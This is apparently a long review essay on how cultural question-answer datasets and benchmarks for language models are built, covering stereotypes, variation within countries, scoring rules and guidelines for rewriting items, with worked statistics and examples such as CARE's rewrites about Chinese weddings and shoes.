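Writing questions by hand is slow, so some projects automatically collect general statements about groups and use them as raw material. CANDLE, which Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues published in 2023, takes them from a large collection of web pages. It finds sentences that mention a country, religion or occupation, and keeps general claims while discarding reports of particular events. For example, it would keep "Germans eat white asparagus in spring" but not "we had asparagus in Munich last May". It then sorts the sentences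 by topic, such as food or clothing, clusters those with similar meanings and scores each cluster by how interesting it is.

These steps suit someone who wants general knowledge, but they favour generic statements. The discarded sentence about Munich records who ate the asparagus, where and when, while the one that is kept leaves out the people and the place. Grouping similar sentences also makes a claim look better supported when many pages repeat it, even if those pages copied it from each other.

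CultureBank (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) draws on TikTok and Reddit, including posts about culture shock. A language model extracts the group, the behaviour and the situation from the comments. The pipeline then merges similar descriptions and records how far the commenters agreed. This keeps more context than CANDLE does. Myung and colleagues object that the comments are in English and that social media cannot fully capture everyday behaviour. People are also more likely to post about a custom that surprised them than about one they hardly noticed.

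The earlier StereoKG project collected questions about five nationalities and five religious groups from Twitter and Reddit. Questions are a risky source because they often presuppose a generalisation. Somebody who asks why the French are so rude has not claimed to have evidence that they are, but a program that turns the question into a statement produces "the French are rude". According to Myung and colleagues, StereoKG contains many noisy and inappropriate assertions because its makers did not filter them enough.

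Nguyen, Razniewski and Weikum built MANGO by prompting GPT-3.5 instead of using source texts. Some prompts named a concept, such as tipping, and asked how different cultures treat it, while others named a culture and asked about its habits. A model then summarised groups of similar answers, which yielded about 167,000 assertions. A checker can trace a CANDLE assertion to its web page and see whether the writer meant all Germans or the guests at one hotel, but MANGO's assertions have no source page to check.

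A model may also default to whatever is famous. When Myung and colleagues had people examine GPT-4's wrong answers to BLEnD questions, the reviewers judged 48 per cent of the responses about Ethiopia to be stereotypical. Asked about food in West Java, the model frequently answered "seblak", one of the region's best-known dishes, so a dataset built from such answers would overrepresent it.

In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) report one of the few audits of this kind of material. They had GPT-4o generate if-then statements about daily life in five countries, such as what a person does after a particular step in a wedding, and link them into chains, in both English and the national language. For four of the countries, two native speakers read a sample about weddings and death and judged whether each statement contained "overly generalized, stereotypical, or unfair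 assumptions" about people in the culture. The table gives the share of "yes" judgements.

| Country | English | National language |
|---|---|---|
| China | 0% | 0% |
| Egypt | 0% | 3.3% |
| Indonesia | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| Japan | 8.3% | 20.0% |

The samples are small. Tonga and colleagues report 30 assertions, and the percentages imply 30 for each country and language, since 1.7 per cent is one judgement in 60 and there were two judges. Japan's 20 per cent is 12 judgements, which could come from as few as six statements if the judges agreed. Even where the judges faulted none of the 30 statements, the true rate could be nearly 10 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

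The wording of the instruction may also have lowered the figures. It combines overgeneralisation, stereotypes and unfairness in one question, and its examples are gender roles, religion, ethnicity, region and class. A judge thinking of these might well accept a statement that all brides wear the same colour, because it is not offensive. The model also often used words such as "might" and "will likely", which made its claims weaker and harder to fault.

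Some of the low figures may be due to statements that apply everywhere, which cannot stereotype a particular group. In a separate check of the same material, annotators considered only 13 per cent of the Arabic statements about Egypt specific to that country. But they considered 81 per cent of the English statements about China specific to China, and the judges found no stereotypes in those either.

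Errors were more common than stereotypes in at least one case. Annotators rejected 29 per cent of the Indonesian-language statements as incorrect, while 5 per cent of judgements in the audit found a sweeping or unfair assumption. The two checks used different samples, so the comparison is rough. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and its results may not hold for newer models.

### What would surprise an American

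Instructions may lead even a native who knows the country well to describe it as a foreigner would see it. The question writers for *CulturalTeaming* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), the forerunner of CulturalBench, were mostly computer science students. The first question in their instructions was "What makes your culture so different from US mainstream culture?" The instructions suggested thinking of moments of culture shock, or of things that would surprise people from the US. The wrong options were supposed to suit a different culture, such as US culture.

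The sample question in the instructions is about what interviewers often ask women applying for a job in China. The correct answer is whether they are married, and the wrong options include their education and their favourite food. Employers in China presumably ask women about their education too, probably more often than about marriage. Education is counted as a wrong answer because American employers also ask about it.

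Instructions of this kind favour what is distinctive over what is common. A habit that only a minority of Chinese people have can become an item if Americans find it strange, but one that nearly all Chinese people share with Americans never does. Tessler and Goodman's account of generics would predict the same choice. Even if every item in such a dataset were true, the country would still seem more exotic than it is.

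The project's writers also rated how common the situation in each question was in the culture, from 1 for "rare" to 5 for "always". One writer gave a 4 to an item in which children in Turkey typically leave their parents' home when they find a spouse. A developer could use these ratings to set aside the rarer customs, but each rating is one person's estimate. Some writers may also have known the culture mainly through their families, since only 30 of the 46 participants reported having lived outside the US for at least a year.

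The writers also had to make their questions difficult. They tested each one on GPT-3.5 and revised it, aiming to make the model answer wrongly. One suggested trick was to change words of quantity, for example from "often" to "sometimes" or from "the most" to "a few". These words limit a generalisation, but writers who used this trick chose them for their effect on the model, so readers can't infer from a "sometimes" added this way how many people follow the custom.

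In another respect, the contest works against clichés. A model trained on much of the web can already answer a question about the Chinese using chopsticks, so a writer who wants to stump it has to ask about something less famous. One question asks what counts as vegetarian in India. Three options give different rules about eggs, seafood and root vegetables, and the correct answer is "all of the above", because Indians use the word for all of these diets. That answer describes India more accurately than any one of the rules would. Of the models that Chiu and colleagues tested, only GPT-4 got it right.

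CulturalBench rewards associating a country with its best-known features, at least to some extent. Chiu and colleagues ignored the questions and picked the option whose embedding was closest to that of the country's name. Embeddings represent words as lists of numbers, so that words with related meanings or uses lie close together. This method was right 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. A model can therefore gain points by naming whatever people most often mention together with a country, which is also how it would produce a cliché. The result does not prove that the correct answers are clichés, because a dish that people really do eat in Peru will also appear in texts about Peru.

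*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* argues that even the choice of topics can reflect an outsider's view. If every country has to fill the same categories, such as food, holidays and history, the organisers have decided in advance what matters in a culture. Its guideline therefore lets annotators decide what counts as their culture. CulturalBench also had its writers start from their own experience, and their interests differed by country. Food accounted for 39 per cent of the questions from Italy, and religion for 24 per cent of those from Israel. A tourist might have expected both emphases, so letting writers choose their topics does not guarantee that the data will avoid the familiar picture of a country.

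### Datasets that collect stereotypes on purpose

A developer testing whether a model treats Scots as stingy first needs to know that this stereotype exists. Several projects, including SeeGULL, SHADES, AfriStereo and IndoBias, have compiled stereotypes for such tests. SeeGULL, from 2023, pairs groups from 178 countries with attributes. Language models proposed the pairs, and annotators marked those they recognised as stereotypes. SHADES, from 2025, has over 300 stereotypes in 16 languages, which native speakers helped to collect and translate. For AfriStereo, researchers asked people in Senegal, Kenya and Nigeria about stereotypes they knew.

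The instructions for such datasets ask whether a belief exists in a society, not whether it is true or whether the annotator shares it. If annotators marked only the beliefs they held, the most offensive ones might be missing, and the developer could not test for them.

The problem starts when somebody reuses the items as knowledge. For example, a team gathering cultural training data may find a file of groups, attributes and approval scores. If the team overlooks the instructions, it will read approval as confirmation that a statement is true, when it only meant that people say it. A program could then turn a group and its attribute into a question, such as one about what Scots are like, with "stingy" as the reference answer.

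The usual signs of quality would not reveal the mistake, because the items come from native speakers and the annotators agree with each other. High agreement is at least some evidence that an answer is right in ordinary cultural data, but in a stereotype collection it shows that the belief is well known. A team that kept only the items with the most votes would therefore end up with the best-known prejudices.

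The items can still be used as a record of what people believe. "What do people in Britain traditionally say about Scots and money?" has a correct answer, as long as the wording attributes the belief to people rather than presenting it as fact.

A team also should not use the collections as a list of statements to delete from its cultural data. Nobody asked the annotators whether the beliefs were true, and some have a basis in fact, such as the association of Italians with espresso.

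## How much people within a country differ, and how data can record it

The more people within a country differ, the more information a dataset loses by storing only one answer per country. Researchers have measured these differences, mostly in values such as respect for authority, and some dataset builders have found ways to store more than one answer.

### Why the country is the usual unit

Nationality is convenient because recruitment sites can filter people by it and large opinion surveys publish their results by country. It is also somewhat informative. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, reject country as a stand-in for culture, but they grant that people who grow up in the same country have a good deal in common because schools, media and political institutions tend to be national.

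Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, surveyed 57 papers on culture and language technology from 2022 to 2024. They found that 36 per cent used nationality as a proxy (a measurable substitute) for culture. In 28 per cent, the writers admitted that their proxy, whether nationality or something else, was too coarse to capture variation within groups. Zhou and colleagues counted only limitations that the writers stated, so the share of papers with this problem is probably higher. Bagheri Nezhad cites a survey of 105 benchmarks in which Wu and colleagues (2025) also found a concentration on national categories, as well as on majority populations and dominant languages.

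Some borders never followed cultural lines. Taras and colleagues give the example of Nigeria, which the British created in 1914 by merging two neighbouring colonies for administrative convenience. A question about "weddings in Nigeria" therefore covers peoples with different languages, religions and ceremonies. Elsewhere, people on both sides of a border share nearly the same customs, and a dataset organised by country records these customs twice, as if they were two cultures.

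Zhou and colleagues also argue, more radically, that programs that collect customs from social media can only learn stereotypes, because they mainly collect shared beliefs about how a group behaves rather than the behaviour itself. For example, many people in the American Midwest call a fizzy drink "pop", so the word is a clue to where a speaker comes from. Once people notice this, "Midwesterners say pop" becomes common knowledge, which others can repeat or joke about.

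That argument goes too far, since a widely repeated belief can be accurate, and someone who describes their own kitchen on Reddit is giving some first-hand evidence. But it does show why a count of comments is a poor guide to how common a custom is, as a hundred people may mention the custom because it is famous.

### Six faults in cultural benchmarks

AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, compared 20 hand-picked benchmarks with how anthropologists study culture and found six recurring faults. The last column of the table shows how many benchmarks they marked with each fault, out of the 21 they actually list.

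| Fault | Example | Marked |
|---|---|---|
| The material comes from websites whose users are mostly Western, urban and male | Social Chemistry 101 draws on Reddit | 20 |
| The benchmark treats a country as a culture | CulturalAtlas attaches norms to countries | 6 |
| A few annotators stand for a whole group | SeaExam puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label | 16 |
| Moral questions shrink to rating scales or yes-or-no answers | MoralBench treats ethics as a set of consensus scores | 7 |
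| The majority's judgement becomes the correct answer | Social Chemistry 101 collects differing explanations, but models train on the commonest answer | 6 |
| Questions lack historical or social context | CulturalAtlas reduces culture to trivia | 4 |

These counts are rough. CulturalBench is not marked as treating countries as cultures, although it recruits its annotators by nationality, or as assuming consensus, although it discards any question on which fewer than four of five people agree. The figures for at least the second and fifth faults therefore look too low. One of the 21 entries, CoCo-LM, is also a method for training models, not a benchmark.

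The second, third and fifth faults all cause flattening, the loss of real variation in how a dataset or model describes people. A benchmark has all three faults when its builders ask about a country, collect answers from a handful of its citizens and keep only the most popular one. AlKhamissi and colleagues want datasets to record disagreement because anthropologists regard it as a normal part of cultural life, whereas keeping only the most popular answer treats it as error. They would still keep the nation as one layer among several, alongside local communities and people living abroad.

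### How much of the variation lies within countries

Taras and colleagues combined 558 studies that used the framework of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch psychologist who in 1980 began ranking countries by their average values. The framework has four scales. Power distance is how far people accept unequal power as normal, and individualism is how far they prefer to act as individuals rather than as members of a group. Masculinity is Hofstede's term for the weight people give to success and competition over care and quality of life. Uncertainty avoidance is how nervous people get in unclear situations.

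Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures spread and can be divided into a part between groups and a part within them. Differences between the 32 countries and regions in the study accounted for 16 to 21 per cent of the variance, depending on the scale. The other 79 to 84 per cent lay within countries and regions.

Each data point in this analysis is the average of a whole sample, such as a class of students or a group of managers, so the figures do not describe individuals. Taras and colleagues cite Gerhart and Fang's (2005) re-analysis of Hofstede's data, in which country explained only 1 to 7 per cent of the variance in individuals' answers to the survey questions. Hofstede had estimated 4.2 per cent.

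On some scales, other groupings explained more of the variance than country did. Occupation, divided into only seven categories, accounted for about half the variance in power distance. Taras and colleagues suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may have work values closer to those of a lawyer in Shanghai than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away. Age and sex explained very little. An annotator who changes "Chinese people value hierarchy" to "older Chinese people value hierarchy" may therefore not make the claim much more accurate.

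Taras and colleagues think the country may be the best grouping available for language, food and traditions, so they exclude these from their conclusion. This is a large exception for cultural question-answer data, much of which is about food and traditions. Even so, the split votes in BLEnD suggest that people from the same country differ over everyday habits too.

A second line of research finds that countries differ less in their values than people tend to think. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three sets of survey data covering about 169,000 people. One set came from students and teachers in 67 countries, and the other two from representative samples in 19 European countries and in 62 countries around the world. Countries agreed more than they disagreed about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere rated values connected with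 autonomy, competence and close relationships as highly important. Conformity was the only value for which the pattern suggested that people within a country share it and that it could serve as a measure of the country's culture.

A statement can be true of most people in a country and still mislead. The evidence supports "Mexicans value close relationships", but a reader who sees it in a file about Mexico will probably infer that people in other countries value them less. Annotators usually check whether a claim is true of the group, which would not catch this problem.

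More recently, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studied people's reactions to chatbots. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four responses to each. The responses varied in whether they favoured traditional or secular values, and security or self-expression.

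In all five countries, preferences centred on the balanced responses, but substantial numbers of people leaned in each direction. The 21 language models that Zhang and colleagues tested varied much less. Nearly all their answers in English were on the secular and self-expressive side, and the range of those answers covered only 41 per cent of people's preferences. Developers who recorded only the majority's choice in each country would have left out the preferences of sizeable minorities in all five.

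### The case for nations

National averages keep showing sensible patterns even though countries explain so little of how people differ. In *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?*, Minkov and Hofstede (2012) defended the nation as a unit by comparing regions. According to Van Pinxteren (2019), in *National Culture and Africa Revisited*, they took average answers to the World Values Survey, a large international poll, from 299 regions in 28 countries, and used cluster analysis to group regions with similar profiles. The clusters largely matched nations, whereas if national culture meant little, a region would have been as likely to cluster with regions abroad as with others from its own country. Even in sub-Saharan Africa, where colonial borders give the most reason for doubt, 58 of 64 regions clustered with the rest of their country.

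Van Pinxteren points out that this method can miss differences between peoples. If two peoples live in equal proportions in two regions, both regions will have the same average as the country, however different the peoples are. He therefore repeated the test with ethnic and language groups, using a 2014–15 survey of African countries. Of 187 groups in 26 countries south of the Sahara, 126 (67 per cent) clustered with others from their own country. All nine groups in Botswana did so, but Zambia's four groups fell into four different clusters and Uganda's 14 into nine.

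His survey was mainly about democracy and government, so the choice of questions may explain part of the drop from 91 to 67 per cent. The results do show that the nation is a good unit for some countries and a bad one for others. To know whether "Uganda" was a reasonable label, a dataset builder would have to check how much people within Uganda differ.

Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021), in *On “Nationology”*, give a broader defence of nations as units for studying culture. They argue that culture is collective by definition, so looking for it in differences between individuals is a mistake. They compare a national culture to a gravitational field that holds individuals in orbit around a centre. When they averaged people's values by town or region, nation accounted for most of the remaining variation, and adding ethnic, linguistic or religious groups explained almost nothing more.

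This is easier to reconcile with the figure of 4.2 per cent than it looks, because averaging removes most individual differences. Suppose 4.2 per cent of the variance between people lies between countries and 95.8 per cent lies within them. For the averages of random samples of 100 people, the part within countries is only a hundredth as large, and the share between countries becomes

4.2 / (4.2 + 95.8/100) ≈ 0.81

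The country explains 4.2 per cent of the variance in individual people's values, but 81 per cent when the same values are averaged. Both sides can be right, since one is describing people and the other is describing averages.

By the same arithmetic, if the samples in Taras and colleagues' analysis had been large random cross-sections of each country's population, country should have explained most of the differences between them. It explained only about a fifth, presumably because some samples were made up of students and others of managers, and because the studies were done at different times with different questionnaires.

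Regions of one country can also be more like each other than like foreign regions and still differ systematically. *Is “regional culture” a meaningful concept?* used answers from 18,768 people in 60 Russian regions and found that individualism varied between the regions much as it does between countries, including in how it related to wealth.

### What an average says about one person

A user who asks a chatbot about a new colleague from Brazil is asking about one person. Inferring an individual's traits from their group's average is an error called the ecological fallacy.

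Its size can be worked out. Take two equally large countries that differ in some trait, with 20 per cent of the variance between them, which is close to what Taras and colleagues found. Let *d* be the gap between the two national averages, measured in standard deviations within a country (the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and gives a typical distance from the average). Each national average lies *d*/2 from the overall average, so the variance between the countries is (*d*/2)², while the variance within them is 1. The share between them is therefore

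(*d*/2)² / ((*d*/2)² + 1) = 0.2

which gives *d* = 1. The averages differ by one standard deviation, which most psychologists would call a large effect.

If the trait follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread in both countries, the difference between two people drawn at random, one from each country, has a standard deviation √2 times that within each country. The chance that the person from the country with the lower average scores higher is Φ(−1/√2), or 24 per cent, where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. Anyone who used the averages to guess which of the two scores higher would therefore be wrong about one time in four. With Hofstede's 4.2 per cent in place of 20, they would be wrong 38 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a random guess.

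If 20 per cent of the variance in whether people follow a custom lies between two countries, 72 per cent of people might follow it in one and 28 per cent in the other. It would then be true that most people in the first country follow the custom and most in the second do not, but more than a quarter of the people in each country would be exceptions.

Inferences from groups to individuals can even get the direction of a relationship wrong. In 1950 the sociologist W. S. Robinson showed that American states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, although immigrants were less likely to be literate than people born in the country. Immigrants tended to settle in states where literacy was already high.

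*Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013) distinguishes this ordinary fallacy from a more aggressive version, which holds that national culture determines what people do, with no room for other influences or choice. Both can occur in a dataset. An item that gives a character's nationality and asks how he will treat his boss encourages the ordinary fallacy. If the reference answer also says that he will obey because he is Japanese, the item contains the aggressive version.

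### Formats that keep the variation

The simplest way to record these differences is to accept several answers and publish how many people gave each, as BLEnD does. "Fish and chips (2), kebabs (2), burgers (2)" is only slightly longer than "fish and chips", and readers are less likely to mistake it for a rule about the whole country.

Counts record only the answers that annotators had a chance to give. This matters most in preference tuning, where a model usually writes the options. When Zhang and colleagues generated four responses to each request in the normal way, on average only 15 per cent of the sets contained a response that leaned towards traditional values. Asking a model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60 per cent.

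They used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses, so developers can see how preferences were divided as well as which response was most popular. Annotators also explained 44 per cent of their choices in words, which can help distinguish a real difference in values from a misread question.

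A dataset can attach a measure of agreement to a single statement instead of recording separate answers. CultureBank does this using the TikTok and Reddit comments from which it takes its descriptions of behaviour. Developers can use the measure to see that a custom is disputed, but not to find the share of a population that follows it, because commenters are not a random sample.

Sometimes people disagree only because they have different situations in mind. One annotator says that brides in China wear red, thinking of the tea ceremony, while another says white, thinking of the wedding photographs. NormBank, a collection of about 155,000 social norms that Ziems and colleagues published in 2023, deals with this by labelling a behaviour as expected, acceptable or unexpected under specific conditions. These include the setting, such as a restaurant, the roles of the people there and other constraints,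 such as their age. Adding a condition can reverse the label. For example, singing loudly is unexpected in a restaurant but not at a birthday party there.

An annotator can show why people differ by adding conditions to an answer, but not by counting votes alone. But some differences remain however many conditions the annotator adds, because two sisters of similar age in the same town may want different weddings. A thorough record would need both the conditions and a vote count for each case.

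Representative surveys come closest to measuring a whole population. In 2023 Durmus and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published GlobalOpinionQA, which contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international polls. For each question, it gives the percentage of respondents in each surveyed country who chose each option, so no annotator has to guess what fellow citizens think. But pollsters ask about religion, democracy and trust far more often than about snacks or wedding dresses, and people's opinions about a practice don't show how many of them follow it.

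Free-text tests let models describe variation without anyone having to list the possible answers in advance. Bagheri Nezhad cites work in which open-ended questions led to different conclusions about models than multiple choice did, because the models could express uncertainty or mention plausible alternatives. Vo and Koyejo (2026), in *CURE*, used free-text answers in a benchmark called SpecNorm. They started from about 150,000 statements about culture, selected 3,766 that mentioned a region, ethnic group or religion within a country, and had a language model turn each into a short scene with a named type of person. The model under test answers whether a behaviour in the scene is acceptable and justifies its answer in two to four sentences.

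A second model, GPT-5, then scores the explanation's specificity from 0 to 1, based on how well it draws on the norms of the particular group rather than a broad generality. The ten models that Vo and Koyejo tested, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, scored between 0.39 and 0.58. Those models are from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may be out of date. The yes-or-no part alone would have revealed less, because "yes" is correct in 65 per cent of the scenes and a model could do fairly well by always answering "yes".

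The specificity score rewards a model for connecting a person's behaviour with their ethnicity or religion, so it could unintentionally favour an explanation that ascribes one custom to all Pashtuns over one that says families differ. The reference statements are also generalisations, though about smaller groups. Human raters agreed less about specificity than about any other quality they rated, with an agreement of 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

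### Why the scoring rule matters

Keeping several answers achieves little if the scoring rule rewards only the most popular one. Suppose 60 per cent of people in a country give answer A, 30 per cent give B and 10 per cent give C. One model always answers A, and another answers A, B and C in the same proportions as the population. A program scores each answer by comparing it with that of a randomly chosen person.

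The first model matches the person 60 per cent of the time. The second matches when both happen to give the same answer, which has a probability of

0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46

The model that describes the country better gets the lower score. No model can score above 60 per cent under this rule, because any answer other than A is less likely to match. A developer who selects models by accuracy therefore selects for the majority's answer, even if the reference answers came from a perfect random sample.

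A distribution-based score compares proportions instead. Let *pᵢ* be the share of people who give answer *i* and *qᵢ* the share of the model's replies that do so, which a tester can estimate by asking the same question many times. A simple score is the overlap between the two:

Overlap = 1 − ½ Σ |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|

The overlap is 1 when the proportions are identical and 0 when the model never gives an answer that anyone in the population gives. For the model that always says A, the proportions differ from the population's by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. Half their sum is 0.4, so the overlap is 0.6. The model that reproduces the split scores 1. Durmus and colleagues used a related measure, based on the Jensen–Shannon distance, on which these two models would score about 0.51 and 1.

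The overlap can also be unfair, for example with a third model that has no information about the country and picks one of the three answers at random.

| Model | Matches a random person | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives A | 60% | 0.60 |
| Reproduces the split | 46% | 1.00 |
| Picks at random | 33% | 0.73 |

The uninformed model scores higher on overlap than the one that gives the majority's answer. A benchmark that reported only overlap could therefore reward vague answers, just as one that reports only accuracy rewards the majority's answer. It is sensible to publish both scores, along with the score for random guessing.

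A chatbot that answered at random in the right proportions would also be a strange product, because it would tell one user that the British eat kebabs and the next that they eat burgers, and neither would learn that people differ. A better test would be whether a model can state the proportions in a single reply, such as "mostly A, though about a third say B". The same formula works if the tester takes the *qᵢ* from the proportions the model states.

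### Cost, and the user who wants one answer

The obvious objection to measuring how much people disagree is that it takes many more answers. Five annotators are enough to show that people disagree, but not how much. If 60 per cent of a population gives some answer, the share in a random sample of five has a standard error of 22 percentage points. A margin of error of 10 points at 95 per cent confidence requires about 92 people. BLEnD has 500 questions for each of 16 places, so collecting 92 answers to each question in each place would take 736,000 answers, compared with 40,000 for five. The annotators would also have to be representative of each place, which is harder to arrange than recruiting more of them.

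Most questions, such as the name of Portugal's longest river, don't need a large sample. A project could ask five people every question and save the larger samples for questions on which the five disagree. The first round would miss some splits, but not many large ones. When 40 per cent of the population differs from the majority, five randomly chosen people all give the majority's answer only about 8 per cent of the time. Recording the conditions under which an answer holds takes even less work, since one well-informed annotator can note that a custom is rural.

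The other objection is that users often want one answer they can act on. Someone packing for a wedding in Delhi tomorrow needs to know what to wear and has little use for a table of percentages. But a developer can reduce a 60/30/10 split between answers A, B and C to "A", whereas nobody can recover the split from a dataset that stored only "A".

The best single answer can also differ from the most popular one, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose a host asks what to cook for ten visitors from a country where 90 per cent of people eat pork. A dataset with one answer per country would support recommending pork. But if the visitors were a random group, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one doesn't eat it, so the useful answer would be to cook chicken or ask them first.

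## How questions and answers are rewritten

Collecting more answers is expensive, so a project may prefer to reword the items it already has. *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) published the whole guideline its annotators followed for this, with examples of rewritten items. These examples can be checked against what is known about the customs they describe, unlike CVQA's undefined rule against stereotyping.

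### Nine annotators and five steps

Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Sony built CARE, a dataset for preference tuning. It contains 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab, Japanese and foreign cultures. Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese native speakers curated it. The Arab League has 22 member states, so the two Arab annotators had to judge items about many countries where they had probably never lived.

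The annotators first filter out questions with no cultural content, such as one about the boiling point of water. They then label each remaining item with the culture it concerns and its geographic scope, such as a whole nation or a smaller area. Next they flag items that are morally sensitive or whose answers may change over time, and sort all the items into five categories. Finally, they rewrite the questions and answers to keep out stereotypes and overgeneralisations.

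The scope label is set in the second step, before rewriting. If an annotator limits an item to one province while rewriting it, the label becomes wrong and somebody has to correct it.

An annotator can rewrite an item in five main ways, and often combines several. The table shows each one applied to a made-up item, "What do the British drink?", with the answer "Tea".

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
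| Narrowing the topic (asking about one specific practice) | What do the British drink with breakfast? |
| Narrowing the group (covering fewer people) | What do older people in Britain drink? |
| Adding a hedge (a word or phrase that limits the claim) | Many of them drink tea. |
| Listing alternatives | Tea, coffee, beer and much else. |
| Giving causes or conditions | It depends on the time of day. |

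The first two usually change the question and the last three the answer, although a hedge can go in either.

### Shoes at home

One item in CARE's guideline narrows a question about footwear at home to "Do Chinese people wear outdoor shoes at home?" A general question about footwear could be answered with slippers, socks, sandals or bare feet, so a dataset that stored only "slippers" would be wrong about people who don't wear them. The narrower question avoids this because its answer doesn't depend on what people change into.

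However, "Chinese people" still means some 1.4 billion people, and a plain "no" makes a claim about all of them. If someone asks whether the windows are open and half of them are, neither "yes" nor "no" is a good answer, because "no" suggests that they are all shut. Similarly, "no" to the question about shoes suggests that Chinese people generally don't wear them indoors, though strictly it could mean only that some don't. An annotator could avoid this by asking "Do most people in China take off their outdoor shoes at home?", since "yes" would then mean only that more than half do.

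Other projects would have rejected the rewrite because it is a yes-or-no question. The guideline in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* bars such questions, and under BLEnD's guideline, writers had to turn them into open ones. The ban makes sense for a benchmark because a model that guesses will be right about half the time. Guessing matters less in preference tuning, where people rate whole responses, and a good response can go beyond "no" to say who does keep their shoes on.

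### The colour of the dress

The item about the colour of a bride's dress in China goes back to *GeoMLAMA* (Yin, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark that Guo and colleagues drew on. It tested earlier language models on fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "In traditional Chinese weddings, the color of wedding dress is usually ____". The sentence has two hedges. "Traditional" excludes some weddings, and "usually" allows for exceptions among the rest.

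Yin and colleagues dropped both hedges when they tested GPT-3, which took questions instead of sentences with blanks. In their example, the Chinese sentence became "What is the color of wedding dress in an American wedding?" The country also changed, presumably by mistake. People who convert sentences into questions tend to drop the qualifications because a question sounds more natural without them, so this can happen even if nobody believes that all brides dress alike.

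CARE's rewrite limits the question to traditional weddings, which restores the first of the two hedges. "Red" is a much safer answer because it no longer conflicts with the white gowns that many brides also wear.

But the answer also becomes less informative. People call a Chinese wedding traditional partly because the bride wears red, so the answer is close to true by definition. It does not show how many couples have such a wedding, or what the bride at a particular Chinese wedding will wear. The question still does not specify which ethnic group's tradition it concerns.

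The evidence for "red" was also thin in the source. Yin and colleagues checked their answers with a survey that drew 33 responses from five countries, or fewer than seven per country on average, and kept the answers that had majority support. They allowed several correct answers, such as both rice and bread for the staple food of Iran, but the prompts about China had an average of only 1.12 correct answers each. A survey of this size can confirm that red is a familiar answer, but not how common the red dress is today.

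### Drying clothes

CARE's guideline turns an item about how Chinese people dry their clothes into one about how common a practice is. The rewritten answer hedges by attributing air-drying to "many families" and explains why families differ by mentioning conditions such as climate and region. Clothes drying is also among the 16 concepts that Yin and colleagues used.

This is the most careful of the three rewrites, because the statement that people vary is in the answer itself. Yet "many" is weaker than the evidence supports. China Appliance, a trade publication, reported in about 2016 that fewer than 1 per cent of households had a dryer, so more than 99 per cent were drying their clothes without one. Readers told that many families air-dry will probably assume that a sizeable minority don't. "Nearly all families" would have been more accurate at the time, although it sounds more like an overgeneralisation.

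The conditions are partly right, because climate and region did affect who wanted a dryer. China Appliance quotes a manager at the manufacturer Whirlpool as saying that demand came mainly from southern China and the middle and lower Yangtze, where the early-summer rains make it hard to dry anything outdoors. But climate and region could not have explained much about how the country dried its clothes while hardly anyone owned a dryer.

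This may be changing, since Zhao and Caroni report in *Unlocking the Energy Efficiency Potential of Washing Machines in China* that dryer ownership is expanding rapidly. The phrase "many families" could therefore become accurate without anyone editing it, and later become an exaggeration. Items like this need a date, which is more useful to a later reader than another hedge.

The three rewrites also differ in where they put the limit. The wedding rewrite puts it in the question, while the drying rewrite puts it mainly in the answer. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* favours putting it in the question. Its guideline requires that the answer be a single item, not a list, and that its correctness not depend on context missing from the question. An annotator following those rules could ask about traditional weddings, but could not list alternatives or reply that it depends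 on the region.

Narrowing a question makes the answer easier to score, but users will still ask the broad version. Someone who wants to know what colour brides wear in China is unlikely to specify a traditional ceremony. A dataset that contains only the narrow question has no example of how to handle the broad one. The drying item provides such an example, which is more useful in training data than in a benchmark.

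### Why a narrower question can still contain a stereotype

Narrowing a question does not remove its presuppositions, such as the rudeness in the question about why the French are so rude. It can also add new ones. Suppose an annotator changes "How do Scots behave in pubs?" to "What excuses do Scots make to avoid buying a round?" The second question is more specific, since it is about one practice, but it also presupposes the stereotype that Scots are stingy, which the first did not. Hedging the answer would not help, because "They often say they have left their wallet at home" qualifies only how often Scots use this excuse and still implies that they are looking for one.

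A simple check is to reply "they don't" and see whether that answers the question. The reply answers the question about outdoor shoes, where it is one of the two possible answers, but it rejects the question about rounds. Questions that begin with "why" nearly always fail the check because they assume that the habit exists.

The question about brides passes this check in one sense, because brides do wear something, but it still suggests a single colour. "What colours do brides in China wear?" is better because the plural allows for more than one.

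### Narrowing the group, and how far down to go

CARE has 2,809 items with a nationwide scope and 101 with a narrower one. Some of this imbalance is reasonable, because national holidays and voting ages apply to the whole country. But annotators can choose a narrower scope only if they know that a custom differs elsewhere in the country, and they may assume that their own region's customs are national.

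Asking people in several regions is a more reliable way to find out. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked five people in each of five regions of India the same 611 questions about everyday life. They accepted an answer for a region if at least four of the five people gave it. All five regions had an accepted answer to 132 questions, and they all agreed on only 52 of those (39 per cent). For example, people in the north said the most common gift to new parents was jewellery, people in the south said bangles, and people in the east and west said clothes.

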